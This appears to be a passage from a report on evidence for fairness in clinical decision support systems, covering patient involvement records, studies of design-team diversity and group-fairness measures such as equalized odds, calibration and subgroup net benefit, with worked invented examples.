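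When researchers do report involvement, they describe its purpose more fully than its effect. *Patient and public involvement and engagement (PPIE) in Otolaryngology research* examined ten ear, nose and throat trials. Eight clearly stated the aim of involving patients, but none fully described how far the patients had influenced the study. Researchers can easily write an aim before the work starts, but to describe influence, someone has to keep track of what changed.

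### Token members, GRIPP2 and the right to decide

A patient can attend every meeting and still have no influence, which critics call tokenism. Werder and his co-authors use "diversity washing" for a related problem, when an organisation takes shallow steps to appear diverse without making meaningful change. A roster and a group photograph would look the same whether or not the patient had influence, so a developer who wants to answer these criticisms needs records showing that patients influenced the design.

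GRIPP2, a pair of checklists for reporting patient and public involvement, is meant to draw out that information. Staniszewska, Brett and colleagues (2017), in *GRIPP2 reporting checklists*, developed it through three rounds of surveys with patients, researchers, funders and journal editors. The long form has 34 items and suits studies that are mainly about involvement. The short form has five:

1. the aim of involving patients and the public
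2. the methods used
3. the results of involvement, both positive and negative
4. how far involvement influenced the study
5. critical reflections on what went well and what did not

The fourth item comes closest to design change. Staniszewska and colleagues filled in the short form for their own project, which had three patient partners. They report that patients stressed the importance of items on the context and process of involvement. The long form contains items on both, so a reader can match the concern to the finished checklist. But the account has no dated versions of the checklist from beforehand, and the team judged its own involvement to be "very effective".

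Few researchers use GRIPP2, even where involvement is well established. *Systematic review on the frequency and quality of reporting* found that only five of 82 patient-safety studies followed it. Scholz and Bevan (2021), in *Toward more mindful reporting of patient and public involvement in healthcare*, object to relying on it. They found completing the checklist divisive because it singled out the service user on their team, who was as much an author as anyone else. They also argue that a checklist does nothing about tokenism or imbalances of power. They are right that it doesn't change what happens in meetings, but a good report can at least make an imbalance visible.

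Changing the imbalance takes money and authority. Five of the 37 projects that Rambach and colleagues reviewed reported paying participants or giving them protected working time. Without either, involvement favours people who can take part unpaid and in their own time. Payment records prove that the developer treated participation as work. The fee should never depend on whether the participant approves the design.

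The patient members' authority matters more. *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), a study of AI rules for a design classroom, recommends involving people earlier, sharing decisions with them and making it safe to disagree. For a clinical decision support system, the developer could write down at the start that the choice of outcome needs the patient members' agreement, or that no version goes into use until the team has answered their objections in writing. A reviewer could then check the log for a time when the patient members used this power.

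*Patient and public involvement in an evidence synthesis project* offers a model for this kind of record. Its table gives the date of each activity, the number of people with lived experience who took part, and the planned and perceived levels of their involvement. The researchers wanted the group to control the definitions of key terms and the choice of outcomes. They recorded "controlling" for one exercise, in which members ranked outcomes by email, but only "influencing" for the definitions. By December 2021, when two members attended an online meeting, the level had dropped to "contributing". A reviewer has more reason to trust a developer's entries that report success if other entries admit shortfalls like these.

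## Studies of whether diverse teams build fairer systems

With a good decision log, developers can prove that an objection from a patient on the design team changed the software, but many can offer only a list of who was on the team. Such a list supports a claim of fairness only if diverse teams tend to build fairer systems than other teams do. There are plausible reasons to believe this, but few researchers have tested it, and their experiments give it little support.

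### Why a diverse team might build a fairer system

*Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) describes two ways a team's social diversity could improve its work. Members with different backgrounds may know different things, and people in a mixed group may share and question information more carefully.

Different knowledge could help a team notice needs that other developers miss. Standpoint theory, which comes from feminist philosophy, holds that marginalised people can have an advantage here, because people whom an institution serves badly often see its failings more clearly than people whom it serves well. Standpoint theorists treat this as something to investigate case by case, and they think the insight requires active engagement with a group's problems, not just membership of the group. A record of a team member's ethnicity is therefore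 weaker evidence of this insight than a record of, say, her years of work with a patients' association.

This knowledge may matter most when a team decides what the system should predict. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga give the example of a healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Black patients had poorer access to care, so health services spent less on them, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. A team member who had struggled to get an appointment might have objected to using cost this way before anyone trained the model.

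Diverse groups may also have better discussions. People tend to assume colleagues who resemble them know the same things, so they leave useful information unsaid. They are also reluctant to break an apparent consensus and too quick to accept one another's claims. In experiments that Fazelpour and De-Arteaga review, socially diverse groups had fewer of these problems and solved tasks better. Their members nevertheless felt less comfortable and less sure of their answers, so a team's satisfaction with its meetings is a poor guide to how well it worked.

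If team members make different mistakes, combining their judgements can cancel out some of the errors. In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (2024), Wallrich, Opara and colleagues cite Lu Hong and Scott Page for the argument that people with varied abilities and experience should also explore more possible solutions and share fewer blind spots. In some formal models, a varied group can do better than a group whose members are more capable on average.

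But these models usually start with people who think differently. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that the models mostly don't cover whether people of different sexes or ethnic groups think differently. For example, three data scientists from different ethnic backgrounds who took the same course may all fill in missing values with averages. The advantage of thinking differently shrinks when a task is easy or consists of prescribed steps.

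Patients' trust is a separate benefit, since it affects whether people accept a system rather than how well it works. If a community with reason to distrust the authorities takes part in the design, it may trust the tool more. That is good only if the tool deserves it, and the added trust would be misplaced if the participation was token. The closest evidence Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite is that Black men were more likely to agree to preventive care if they saw a Black doctor. This result may not apply to design teams, because patients meet their doctor but rarely know who designed an alert.

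There are also reasons to expect diverse teams to do worse. According to social identity theory, people favour colleagues who share their identity, which can lead to poor communication or open conflict in a mixed team. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams and found that demographically diverse teams had more social categorisation, the habit of sorting colleagues into "us" and "them". People can also overlook good ideas because of who proposes them. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite an analysis of three decades of US doctoral theses, which found that students from under-represented groups were more likely to produce innovative work, but that their new ideas were less likely to earn them academic posts.

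Different arguments for diversity can support different teams. Suppose 40% of a hospital's patients belong to a dominant ethnic group and 20% to each of three others, one of which the health service has long treated badly. One team of five has three members from the dominant group, none from the badly treated group and one from each of the other two. A second team has three members from the badly treated group, none from the dominant group and one from each of the other two.

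Blau's index, a common measure of balance, is one minus the sum of each group's squared share of the team. It is 0.56 for both teams (1 − 0.6² − 0.2² − 0.2²). They would therefore count as equally diverse in a study that uses such an index, even though the first team matches the patient population more closely and the second is more likely to have the knowledge that standpoint theorists value.

### What developers report about their own teams

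Developers who have worked in diverse teams often believe the diversity helped. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, interviewed 25 professionals from four AI projects at one software company in Brazil and Portugal. The projects were a sign-language translator, predictive models for an oil and gas company, language models for education and facial recognition for a cosmetics company. The researchers used grounded theory, which builds categories from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis set in advance.

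They identified six roles for team diversity: spotting bias, encouraging empathy, challenging discrimination, making decisions more inclusive, bringing in expertise and acting as a continuing safeguard. In one project, having a deaf team member led colleagues to reconsider how people would interact with the product, which one participant said had "completely changed the way we worked". Another participant said a team had revised a dataset to include people with vitiligo and other visible skin conditions, whom standard models had failed to represent.

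These examples are good evidence that the proposed mechanisms can operate, but they do not show how often this happens or whether the finished products were fairer. The researchers did not measure any product's behaviour and had no comparison group of homogeneous teams. Several of the published quotations are predictions about imaginary teams. For example, one participant thought an all-White team might have nobody who would notice racial bias. Of the 25 participants, 20 were White, four were mixed-race and one was Black.

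The participants reported no conflict caused by diversity, although other studies of software teams have found such conflict. De Souza Santos and colleagues suggest that the participants may have given socially acceptable answers, because the interviews were not anonymous and the questions focused on reducing bias, which most people regard as good.

The paper's description of its data also contains an error. It gives a total of 4 hours and 49 minutes of recordings, but 25 interviews of at least 23 minutes each would last more than nine and a half hours. Even if three participants answered only in writing, the total would exceed eight hours. The error makes it harder to judge how much material supports the six roles, though it does not invalidate the participants' examples.

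### Women inventors and women's health

Patents and research papers provide much larger samples. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) used software to classify the text of US biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health. This is a relative difference, so if 100 in every 1,000 patents from all-male teams had this focus, 135 in every 1,000 from all-female teams would. AFP reported a smaller difference, 18%, for teams with a female majority. An earlier draft, *Female Inventors and Inventions* (2019), reported a stronger effect when the lead inventor was a woman, which suggests that authority within the team may matter as well as membership.

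Koning describes the analysis of 441,504 patents in an article for The Conversation, and estimates that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced about 6,500 more inventions focused on women, an increase of 12%. The pattern also held within narrow areas of disease, such as atrial flutter (a heart rhythm disorder), so it does not arise only because women work in fields such as gynaecology.

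Studies of medical papers had similar findings. Mathias Nielsen and colleagues analysed 1.5 million papers and linked women's authorship to a greater likelihood of analysing sex or gender, after adjusting for country, disease and research area (reported in Medical Xpress, 2017). A later study of more than 11.5 million papers found that those with women as first and last authors were significantly more likely to report sex (described in Times Higher Education, *Diversity concerns as biomedical papers ‘ignore sex as variable’*).

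These findings are all correlations, and the cause may partly run the other way. Nielsen and colleagues thought it possible that women choose research areas where people already regard sex and gender as important. Adjusting for research area reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because women may still choose laboratories within their field that study sex differences.

Even if the effect is entirely causal, it concerns what people choose to work on. For a CDSS, the closest parallel is the choice of what to predict. A team with several women might be more likely to build an alert for dangerously high blood pressure after childbirth, but their sepsis alert would not necessarily be equally sensitive for women and men.

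Studies can consider a group without checking their results for it. Northwestern University reports that 61% of studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health now consider sex as a biological variable, up from 49% in 2019. Of the studies that consider sex, only 44% analyse or report their results by it, which is about 27% of the total.

### Team diversity and team performance

If diversity made teams much better at their work in general, one could reasonably expect some improvement in fairness too. The most comprehensive evidence comes from a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) by Wallrich and colleagues, who searched in 13 languages and combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. The table gives the average correlations they found between team diversity and performance, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The last column gives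 the estimated range that contains 80% of the true correlations across settings.

| Type of diversity | Examples | Average correlation | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Sex, age, ethnicity | 0.014 | −0.178 to 0.205 |
| Cognitive | Level of education, subject of degree, personality | 0.020 | −0.171 to 0.212 |
| Job-related | Job function, time in the organisation | 0.042 | −0.150 to 0.233 |
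| All types | | 0.024 | −0.167 to 0.215 |

All the average correlations are positive and statistically significant, but far below 0.1, the smallest correlation the researchers had decided in advance to treat as substantial. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.014 means that the more demographically diverse of two randomly chosen teams would perform better about 50.4% of the time. The correlation for ethnic diversity alone was not significantly different from zero.

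The wide ranges suggest that diversity helps in some settings and harms in others. Correlations were more positive for complex or creative tasks and in cultures with less hierarchy. Designing a CDSS is complex, so diversity might help a design team more than the average suggests. Whether members feel safe to speak up may also matter, but Wallrich and colleagues could not test this because too few studies had measured it.

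Nearly half of the studies in the meta-analysis were of management teams, and none of its averages measures fairness. A team could finish on time and please its customers with a system that misses more Black patients than White ones. So the meta-analysis does not refute the claim that diverse teams build fairer systems, but it does rule out the argument that they do so because diversity reliably makes teams much better at whatever they do.

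### An experiment with 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested whether an engineer's background affects the bias of an algorithm. They asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical information found on a job application. About 80% were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers.

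Each engineer's algorithm made predictions for 20,000 people who were not in the training data, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. The researchers knew these people's real scores from an international survey of adult skills, so they could measure errors. They also tested whether changing only a person's recorded sex changed the prediction.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's registered plan, *Biased Programmers?* (2019), describes the biased training data as containing a sample unrepresentative in a way that disadvantaged women.

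| Training data | Extra help | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias; engineers also worked longer |
| Biased | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mainly because predictions varied less and not because bias fell |
| Biased | The reminder and a plain guide to correcting unrepresentative data | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than those who had only the reminder |

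Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of representative data came from the engineers' behaviour, because those who had it put in more effort and responded more to incentives. They found no evidence that female engineers, minority engineers, or engineers who showed less implicit bias about gender and careers in a psychological test wrote less biased code.

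The result is more informative about women than about Black or Latino engineers. Women made up 29% of the engineers, or about 115 people. Only about 5%, or about 20 people, were Black or Latino, which is five in each arm if they were evenly spread. With so few, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. The researchers also could not randomly assign sex or ethnicity, so other differences between engineers, such as experience, could have hidden a real effect or produced a false one.

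Fazelpour and De-Arteaga object that the experiment left little room for diversity to help. The engineers worked alone, so nobody could challenge a colleague's assumption or supply missing information. The researchers had already chosen the outcome, the measure of success and the input variables. They had also disguised the variables' names, so an engineer who knew from experience that a variable was misleading would not have recognised it.

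This is a strong objection to concluding that team diversity never matters. But Fazelpour and De-Arteaga accept that many engineers do work on problems that someone else has defined. For such projects, the experiment is the best evidence available, and it gives no reason to expect that a more diverse group of programmers will produce a fairer model from the same biased data. A hospital that wants different perspectives to influence the model should bring them in before it chooses the data and the outcome.

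### What averaging can and cannot remove

Cowgill and colleagues found one advantage in combining different engineers' predictions. Prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly among men. If one man's algorithm overestimated a person's score, another man's was more likely to do the same. Averaging the predictions of a man and a woman therefore improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men. The engineers did not collaborate, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards.

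A short calculation shows why correlation matters. Suppose that two models predict the blood pressure of the same patients, and that a doctor uses the average of the two predictions. Each model's errors have a variance of *s*, a measure of how widely they scatter around their own mean. The correlation between the two models' errors is *r*. The variance of the averaged error is then:

(s + s + 2rs) ÷ 4 = s(1 + r) ÷ 2

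Averaging leaves the variance at *s* if the errors are perfectly correlated (*r* = 1) and halves it if they are uncorrelated (*r* = 0). In the invented example below, *s* is 100, so each model's random errors are typically about 10 mmHg. Both models also understate blood pressure in Group B by an average of 6 mmHg, perhaps because both were trained on the same faulty records.

| Correlation between errors | Variance after averaging | Typical random error | Average understatement in Group B |
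|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 10.0 mmHg | 6 mmHg |
| 0.8 | 90 | 9.5 mmHg | 6 mmHg |
| 0.2 | 60 | 7.7 mmHg | 6 mmHg |
| 0.0 | 50 | 7.1 mmHg | 6 mmHg |

Averaging the two models' predictions reduces the random errors but not the bias against Group B, because both predictions are 6 mmHg too low and so is their average. If one model were 6 mmHg too low and the other only 2, the average would be 4 mmHg too low, which is better than the first model but worse than the second. Averaging removes a bias completely only when the two models are wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions.

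Correlated errors are easy to confuse with bias against a group. VentureBeat corrected the headline and text of its report on the experiment because it had misinterpreted the findings. The corrected version still concludes that diverse teams will reduce "compounding biases". Cowgill and colleagues found an improvement in accuracy, but the workshop paper does not report that averaging across demographic groups narrowed the gap between predictions for women and men.

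Most design teams also build one model together rather than averaging several. Members' errors can cancel only if they make separate judgements and then combine them, for example by labelling the same patient records independently. If everyone adopts the senior engineer's view in a meeting, the team makes that engineer's errors, however diverse its members are.

### An experiment with pairs of students

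In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier stage of development, when a team decides which features to build. They asked 54 software students to work in 27 pairs on an imaginary AI system for approving bank loans. Each pair discussed 24 proposed features and gave each one a priority from 1 (very low, or do not build) to 4 (high). Reviewers had classified eight of the features as promoting fairness, eight as threatening it and eight as neutral. One feature classified as threatening fairness would flag applicants from poor neighbourhoods for extra checks.

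The researchers formed the pairs at random and collected demographic information afterwards. They counted a pair as diverse if at least one member identified as LGBTQIA+, which gave 13 diverse pairs and 14 others. The pro-fairness score below is the number of fair features that a pair gave top priority plus the number of unfair features that it rejected. The error score is the number of fair features that the pair rejected plus the number of unfair features that it gave top priority.

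| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features given top priority | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Unfair features rejected | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Pro-fairness score | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Error score | 2.15 | 2.29 |
| Fair features given a middle rating | 5.54 | 5.00 |
| Unfair features given a middle rating | 1.31 | 2.29 |

The diverse pairs rejected about one more unfair feature out of eight than the other pairs, but gave top priority to fewer of the fair features. Overall, they scored 0.42 points higher on average, out of 16. That lead would have disappeared if one of the 13 diverse pairs had scored six points lower.

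Magalhães and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance because they considered the sample too small. They still describe the difference in errors as not statistically significant, which only a test could show. They also interpret similar behaviour differently in the two groups, treating middle ratings as careful thought when diverse pairs gave them to fair features, but as hesitation when the other pairs gave them to unfair features.

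The error scores are slightly inconsistent with the rest of the table. Each pair rated 16 features that were either fair or unfair, and each rating belongs in exactly one of the five rows other than the pro-fairness score, which combines two of them. The averages in these five rows should therefore total 16, but they total 15.92 for the diverse pairs and 16.08 for the others. If the other four rows are correct and the pairs rated every feature, the error scores should be 2.23 for the diverse pairs and 2.21 for the others, which removes the diverse pairs' small advantage. On the same assumptions, both kinds of pair gave top priority to about 1.4 or 1.5 unfair features, so the diverse pairs were no less likely to approve unfair features, although they were firmer in rejecting them.

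The title, *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, claims much more than the study found. The students did not build any software whose fairness could be measured. The experiment also covered only one kind of diversity, since it compared pairs that had an LGBTQIA+ member with pairs that did not. By this definition, two gay men formed a diverse pair, but a heterosexual man and woman from different ethnic groups did not.

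The researchers also chose to compare the pairs by sexual orientation after the sessions had finished, because it divided them into two groups of similar size. They had a good ethical reason not to ask in advance, since students should not have to disclose their sexuality to take part in a study. But choosing among several characteristics after collecting the data raises the risk of finding a pattern by chance. A larger study could avoid this by naming the characteristic and the main score beforehand, while still collecting the students' answers privately at the end.

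### No known test of a clinical system

No published study appears to have tested whether the make-up of a design team affects the fairness of a clinical decision support system. The closest research concerns people's writing and opinions. *A scientometric analysis of fairness in health AI literature* examined 375 publications and found that White authors, men and people from high-income countries were over-represented, especially as first and last authors. This finding about authorship does not show whose systems are fairer.

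In *Artificial Intelligence Bias in Health Care*, a survey of 151 developers, 13% rated their own work as very fair and about 65% as fair or moderately fair. The three who identified their gender as diverse or undefined rated theirs as barely or moderately fair. Three people are too few to support a conclusion, and developers can misjudge their own systems. Research on the makeup of panels that rate medical language models doesn't address who designs the systems.

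A proper test would be expensive but possible. Researchers could recruit 40 teams of engineers, give them all the same hospital records, and add two patients and a nurse to each of 20 teams chosen at random. The teams would have to choose the outcome, the variables and how to handle missing data themselves, to meet Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's objection. The researchers would then run all 40 systems on the same new patients and compare how unequally each system served different groups. Because teams might choose to predict different things, the researchers would need a common measure, such as how many patients with a serious untreated illness each system found.

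The researchers would also have to decide how the teams should work. *Do diverse teams work better?* (Contreras, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned master's students to teams of four within larger seminar groups. A higher share of women in the seminar went with a better chance of top marks, particularly for women who were native English speakers. In the small teams, however, a higher share of women made non-native speakers more likely to feel that others listened to them. The same people may contribute more or less depending on the format, so a test of clinical design teams should record who spoke and what changed as well as who attended.

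Until someone runs such a test, a developer should not present a diverse roster as evidence that a CDSS treats patients fairly. A record of a specific, tested change, like the invented log entry about people who work nights, can still support a narrower claim, even if diverse teams turn out to build systems that are, on average, no fairer than those of other teams.

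## Statistical evidence: group-fairness measures and the conflicts between them

A developer who cannot rely on a diverse design team as evidence of fairness can test the system itself. An evaluator can calculate most group-fairness measures from a table of test results for each patient group, but the measures often give conflicting results. In a single test, a CDSS can satisfy two common measures and fail two others. If the condition is more common in one group than in another, it may be impossible for the system to satisfy all four.

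### Six measures and the harms they can reveal

In the formulas below, TP (true positives) is the number of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and FN (false negatives) is the number with the condition whom it misses. FP (false positives) is the number without the condition whom it flags, and TN (true negatives) is the number without the condition whom it does not flag. N is the number of patients in the group.

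| Measure | What the evaluator compares between groups | Harm that a gap may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of patients flagged: (TP + FP) ÷ N | One group gets fewer referrals although its needs are the same |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity: TP ÷ (TP + FN) | The system misses more of one group's sick patients, who get treatment late |
| Equalized odds | Sensitivity, and also the false positive rate: FP ÷ (FP + TN) | More missed illness in one group, or more needless tests and worry for its well patients |
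| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value: TP ÷ (TP + FP) | More of one group's alerts are false, so staff may learn to ignore them |
| Calibration within groups | For every predicted risk *s*, the share of patients with that prediction who have the condition, which should equal *s* | The system understates one group's risk, so its patients miss treatment they qualify for |
| Subgroup net benefit | 1 − base rate + λ × (TP − *w* × FP) ÷ N, where λ and *w* reflect the value of treatment and the cost of false alarms | One group gains little from the system, or would be better off without it |

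Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they considered demographic parity seriously flawed. A system could flag the sickest 20% of one group and a random 20% of another and still satisfy demographic parity. A perfectly accurate system would fail the measure whenever illness rates differ between groups, because it would flag a larger share of the group with more illness. Demographic parity is most useful when the groups have similar needs, or when evaluators distrust the recorded diagnoses, which the measure does not use.

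In medicine, the right measure of equal opportunity depends on what clinicians do when a patient is flagged. Hardt and colleagues used the example of lending, where equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. If a flag brings patients help, sick patients are in the position of those borrowers, and the evaluator should compare sensitivity across groups. But if a flag for a high risk of complications leads surgeons to refuse an operation, the patients who lose an opportunity are those who would have had no complications, so the evaluator should compare false positive rates instead.

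Calibration has two definitions. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires only that a given score correspond to the same likelihood of the outcome in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also require that the likelihood match the score. If 45% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% fall ill in both groups, the model meets Chouldechova's definition but not Kleinberg et al.'s, and doctors relying on it would undertreat both groups.

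A perfectly calibrated model can still fail predictive parity. Suppose a system flags 200 patients in each of two groups and gives each patient a predicted risk of either 40% or 80%. In one group, 100 patients have each score, so 120 of the 200 are sick, a positive predictive value of 60%. In the other, 150 patients have the lower score and 50 the higher, so 100 of the 200 are sick, a positive predictive value of 50%. The predicted risks are accurate in both groups, but the positive predictive values differ because the groups have different mixes of risk.

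### An example in which the measures disagree

In another invented example, a CDSS assesses 1,000 patients in each of two groups. The base rate is 30% in Group A and 15% in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 300 | 150 |
| True positives | 240 | 120 |
| False negatives | 60 | 30 |
| False positives | 160 | 80 |
| True negatives | 540 | 770 |
| Share of patients flagged | 40% | 20% |
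| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 22.9% | 9.4% |

The system satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails demographic parity and equalized odds. A critic could correctly object that well patients in Group A are more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as those in the other group. The developer could also correctly reply that the system finds the same share of sick patients in both groups, and that an alert is equally likely to be right in both.

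The false positive rates differ because of simple arithmetic. If 60% of alerts are correct, there are 40 false alerts for every 60 correct ones, so the number of false positives is two-thirds of the number of true positives. More generally:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

where PPV is the positive predictive value. The number of true positives is N × base rate × sensitivity, and the number of well patients is N × (1 − base rate). Dividing the false positives by the well patients gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

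false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

For Group A, the false positive rate is (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × (0.40 ÷ 0.60) × 0.80 = 22.9%. For Group B, it is (0.15 ÷ 0.85) × (0.40 ÷ 0.60) × 0.80 = 9.4%. Only the base rate differs. If base rates differ, a system with the same sensitivity and the same positive predictive value in both groups must have different false positive rates, unless it produces no false positives.

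The developer can choose which quantity differs between groups. The system in this report's first table of invented figures had equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates, so it satisfied equalized odds, but its positive predictive values were 65% and 45%. In the current example, the developer could equalize the false positive rates by discarding 59% of Group A's alerts at random. The positive predictive value would stay at 60%, but sensitivity in Group A would fall from 80% to 33%, and the system would miss 201 of the group's 300 sick patients instead of 60.

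Chouldechova examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates. In the data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended within two years, compared with 39% of White defendants. A false positive in court can mean a harsher penalty, but in a clinic it may mean only an extra blood test, so the same gap in false-positive rates can matter much less there.

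### The same conflict in risk scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for systems that give each patient a predicted risk instead of a yes-or-no flag. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups, in their stricter sense
- balance for the positive class: patients with the condition get the same average score in both groups
- balance for the negative class: patients without the condition get the same average score in both groups

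A system can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts perfectly, giving every sick patient a risk of 100% and every well patient a risk of 0%.

The example above can illustrate the proof. If a model is calibrated, the predicted risks in a group must add up to the number of patients with the condition, which is 300 in Group A and 150 in Group B. Let *x* be the average score of well patients and *y* the average score of sick patients. If both balance conditions hold, *x* and *y* are the same in the two groups, so:

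Group A: 700*x* + 300*y* = 300

Group B: 850*x* + 150*y* = 150

Dividing the first equation by 100 and the second by 50 gives 7*x* + 3*y* = 3 and 17*x* + 3*y* = 3. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 10*x* = 0, so *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates, the two equations would be identical and have many other solutions.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can approximately meet all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Their medical example is a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men. Any imperfect test must either misstate the risk for at least one sex or give different average scores to male and female carriers, or to male and female non-carriers.

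### What the conflict does and does not imply

These results hold however the predictions are made, so replacing the software with a doctor's judgement would not avoid them. If base rates differ between groups, almost any imperfect system will treat the groups unequally by some measure. Failing one measure is therefore a reason to investigate a system, but does not by itself prove that the system is unfair.

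Developers cannot use these results to excuse every gap between groups, though. Sensitivity can be equal even when base rates are very different, as in the example. The size of the conflict also depends on the difference in base rates. If they were 16% and 15%, with the same sensitivity and positive predictive value as before, the false positive rates would be 10.2% and 9.4%. A developer could not then use the theorem to explain false positive rates of 20% and 9%. The results also do not show that the recorded base rates are right, since one group's illness may go undiagnosed more often.

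An evaluator who reports only one fairness measure can miss a conflict with another. *Performance comparison of artificial intelligence models* describes a neural network that predicts which emergency patients will make an unscheduled return visit within 72 hours. Its sensitivity was between 80% and 83% in every subgroup, and the researchers concluded that it identified high-risk patients equitably. But 6.5% of patients aged 18 to 40 returned, compared with 27.4% of those over 65, and the published figures imply a false positive rate of about 16% in the younger group and 39% in the older one.

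Whether this is unfair depends on what the hospital does with the predictions. False alarms do little harm if flagged patients get a phone call the next day, but if doctors keep them in overnight, many older people will stay in hospital unnecessarily.

Trying to remove a gap can also make care worse. Hardt and colleagues describe a way to achieve equalized odds after training by adjusting a system's decisions differently for each group and, if necessary, changing some at random. In the invented example, this method could make Group B's alerts less accurate while leaving Group A's unchanged, so Group A would gain nothing. It would randomly cancel about 4% of Group B's alerts and randomly flag about 15% of its patients without alerts. Group B's sensitivity would remain 80%, but its false positives would rise from 80 to 194.

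Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making decision-makers bear the consequences of poor predictions, because it gives them a reason to collect better data. This is reasonable for a bank, which loses money when its lending decisions get worse, but in a hospital much of the harm would fall on the patients in Group B.

### Measuring benefit instead of equality

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, wanted a measure that would not reward this kind of "levelling down". They started from net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives weighted by their relative harm:

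net benefit = (TP − *w* × FP) ÷ N, where *w* = threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

The threshold determines the weight given to false positives. A doctor who is willing to treat anyone with a risk of 20% or more accepts up to four false positives for each true positive, so each false positive counts for a quarter of a true positive (0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25). At this threshold, the net benefit in the invented example is (240 − 40) ÷ 1,000 = 0.200 in Group A and (120 − 20) ÷ 1,000 = 0.100 in Group B.

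Group B's net benefit is half of Group A's because Group B has half as many sick patients. The net benefit per sick patient is the same in both groups, so the difference doesn't mean that the system serves Group B half as well. Ordinary net benefit is also zero for every group when nobody gets treatment, although the group with more illness suffers more from that policy.

Subgroup net benefit adds the health of each group before the system arrives:

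subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × net benefit

A group scores 1 if nobody in it bears any burden from the condition, and 0 if everyone has the condition and nobody gets treatment. λ is the treatment's effectiveness, from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully effective). Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest setting it to the relative risk reduction from a study of the treatment. If λ is 0.5 and the threshold is 20%, Group A scores 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.200 = 0.800, and Group B scores 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.100 = 0.900. The table compares these scores with the scores under no system and under the two ways of equalising false positive rates.

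| Version | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.150 |
| Original alerts | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Discarding 59% of Group A's alerts | 0.741 | 0.900 | 0.159 |
| Making Group B's alerts less accurate | 0.800 | 0.886 | 0.086 |

Discarding Group A's alerts leaves a wider gap than having no system. Making Group B's alerts less accurate produces the narrowest gap, but only by harming Group B. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore recommend raising the score of the worst-off group instead of simply minimising the gap.

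The paper's main real example is a model that predicts type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors can refer people to a lifestyle programme. It uses records from 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large research database, with a threshold of 15% and a λ of 0.58. The scores with no programme, multiplied by 10,000, were 9,801 for White people and 9,380 for Asian people, who develop diabetes more often. A model that included ethnicity raised them to 9,808 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap by 48 points (95% confidence interval 32 to 66).

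The model that left out ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian people, even though leaving it out might seem fairer. Their score was 32 points lower than with the model that included ethnicity, so they lost more than half of the 55-point gain. Choosing referrals at random also narrowed the gap, but harmed both groups.

In a second example, on lung cancer screening, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues limited scans to 3% of the population and compared ways of allocating them. The best and worst options for the most deprived fifth differed by 4.2 points, but the average for the whole population varied by only 0.8 points. A health service could therefore do noticeably more for the most deprived with little effect on the population average.

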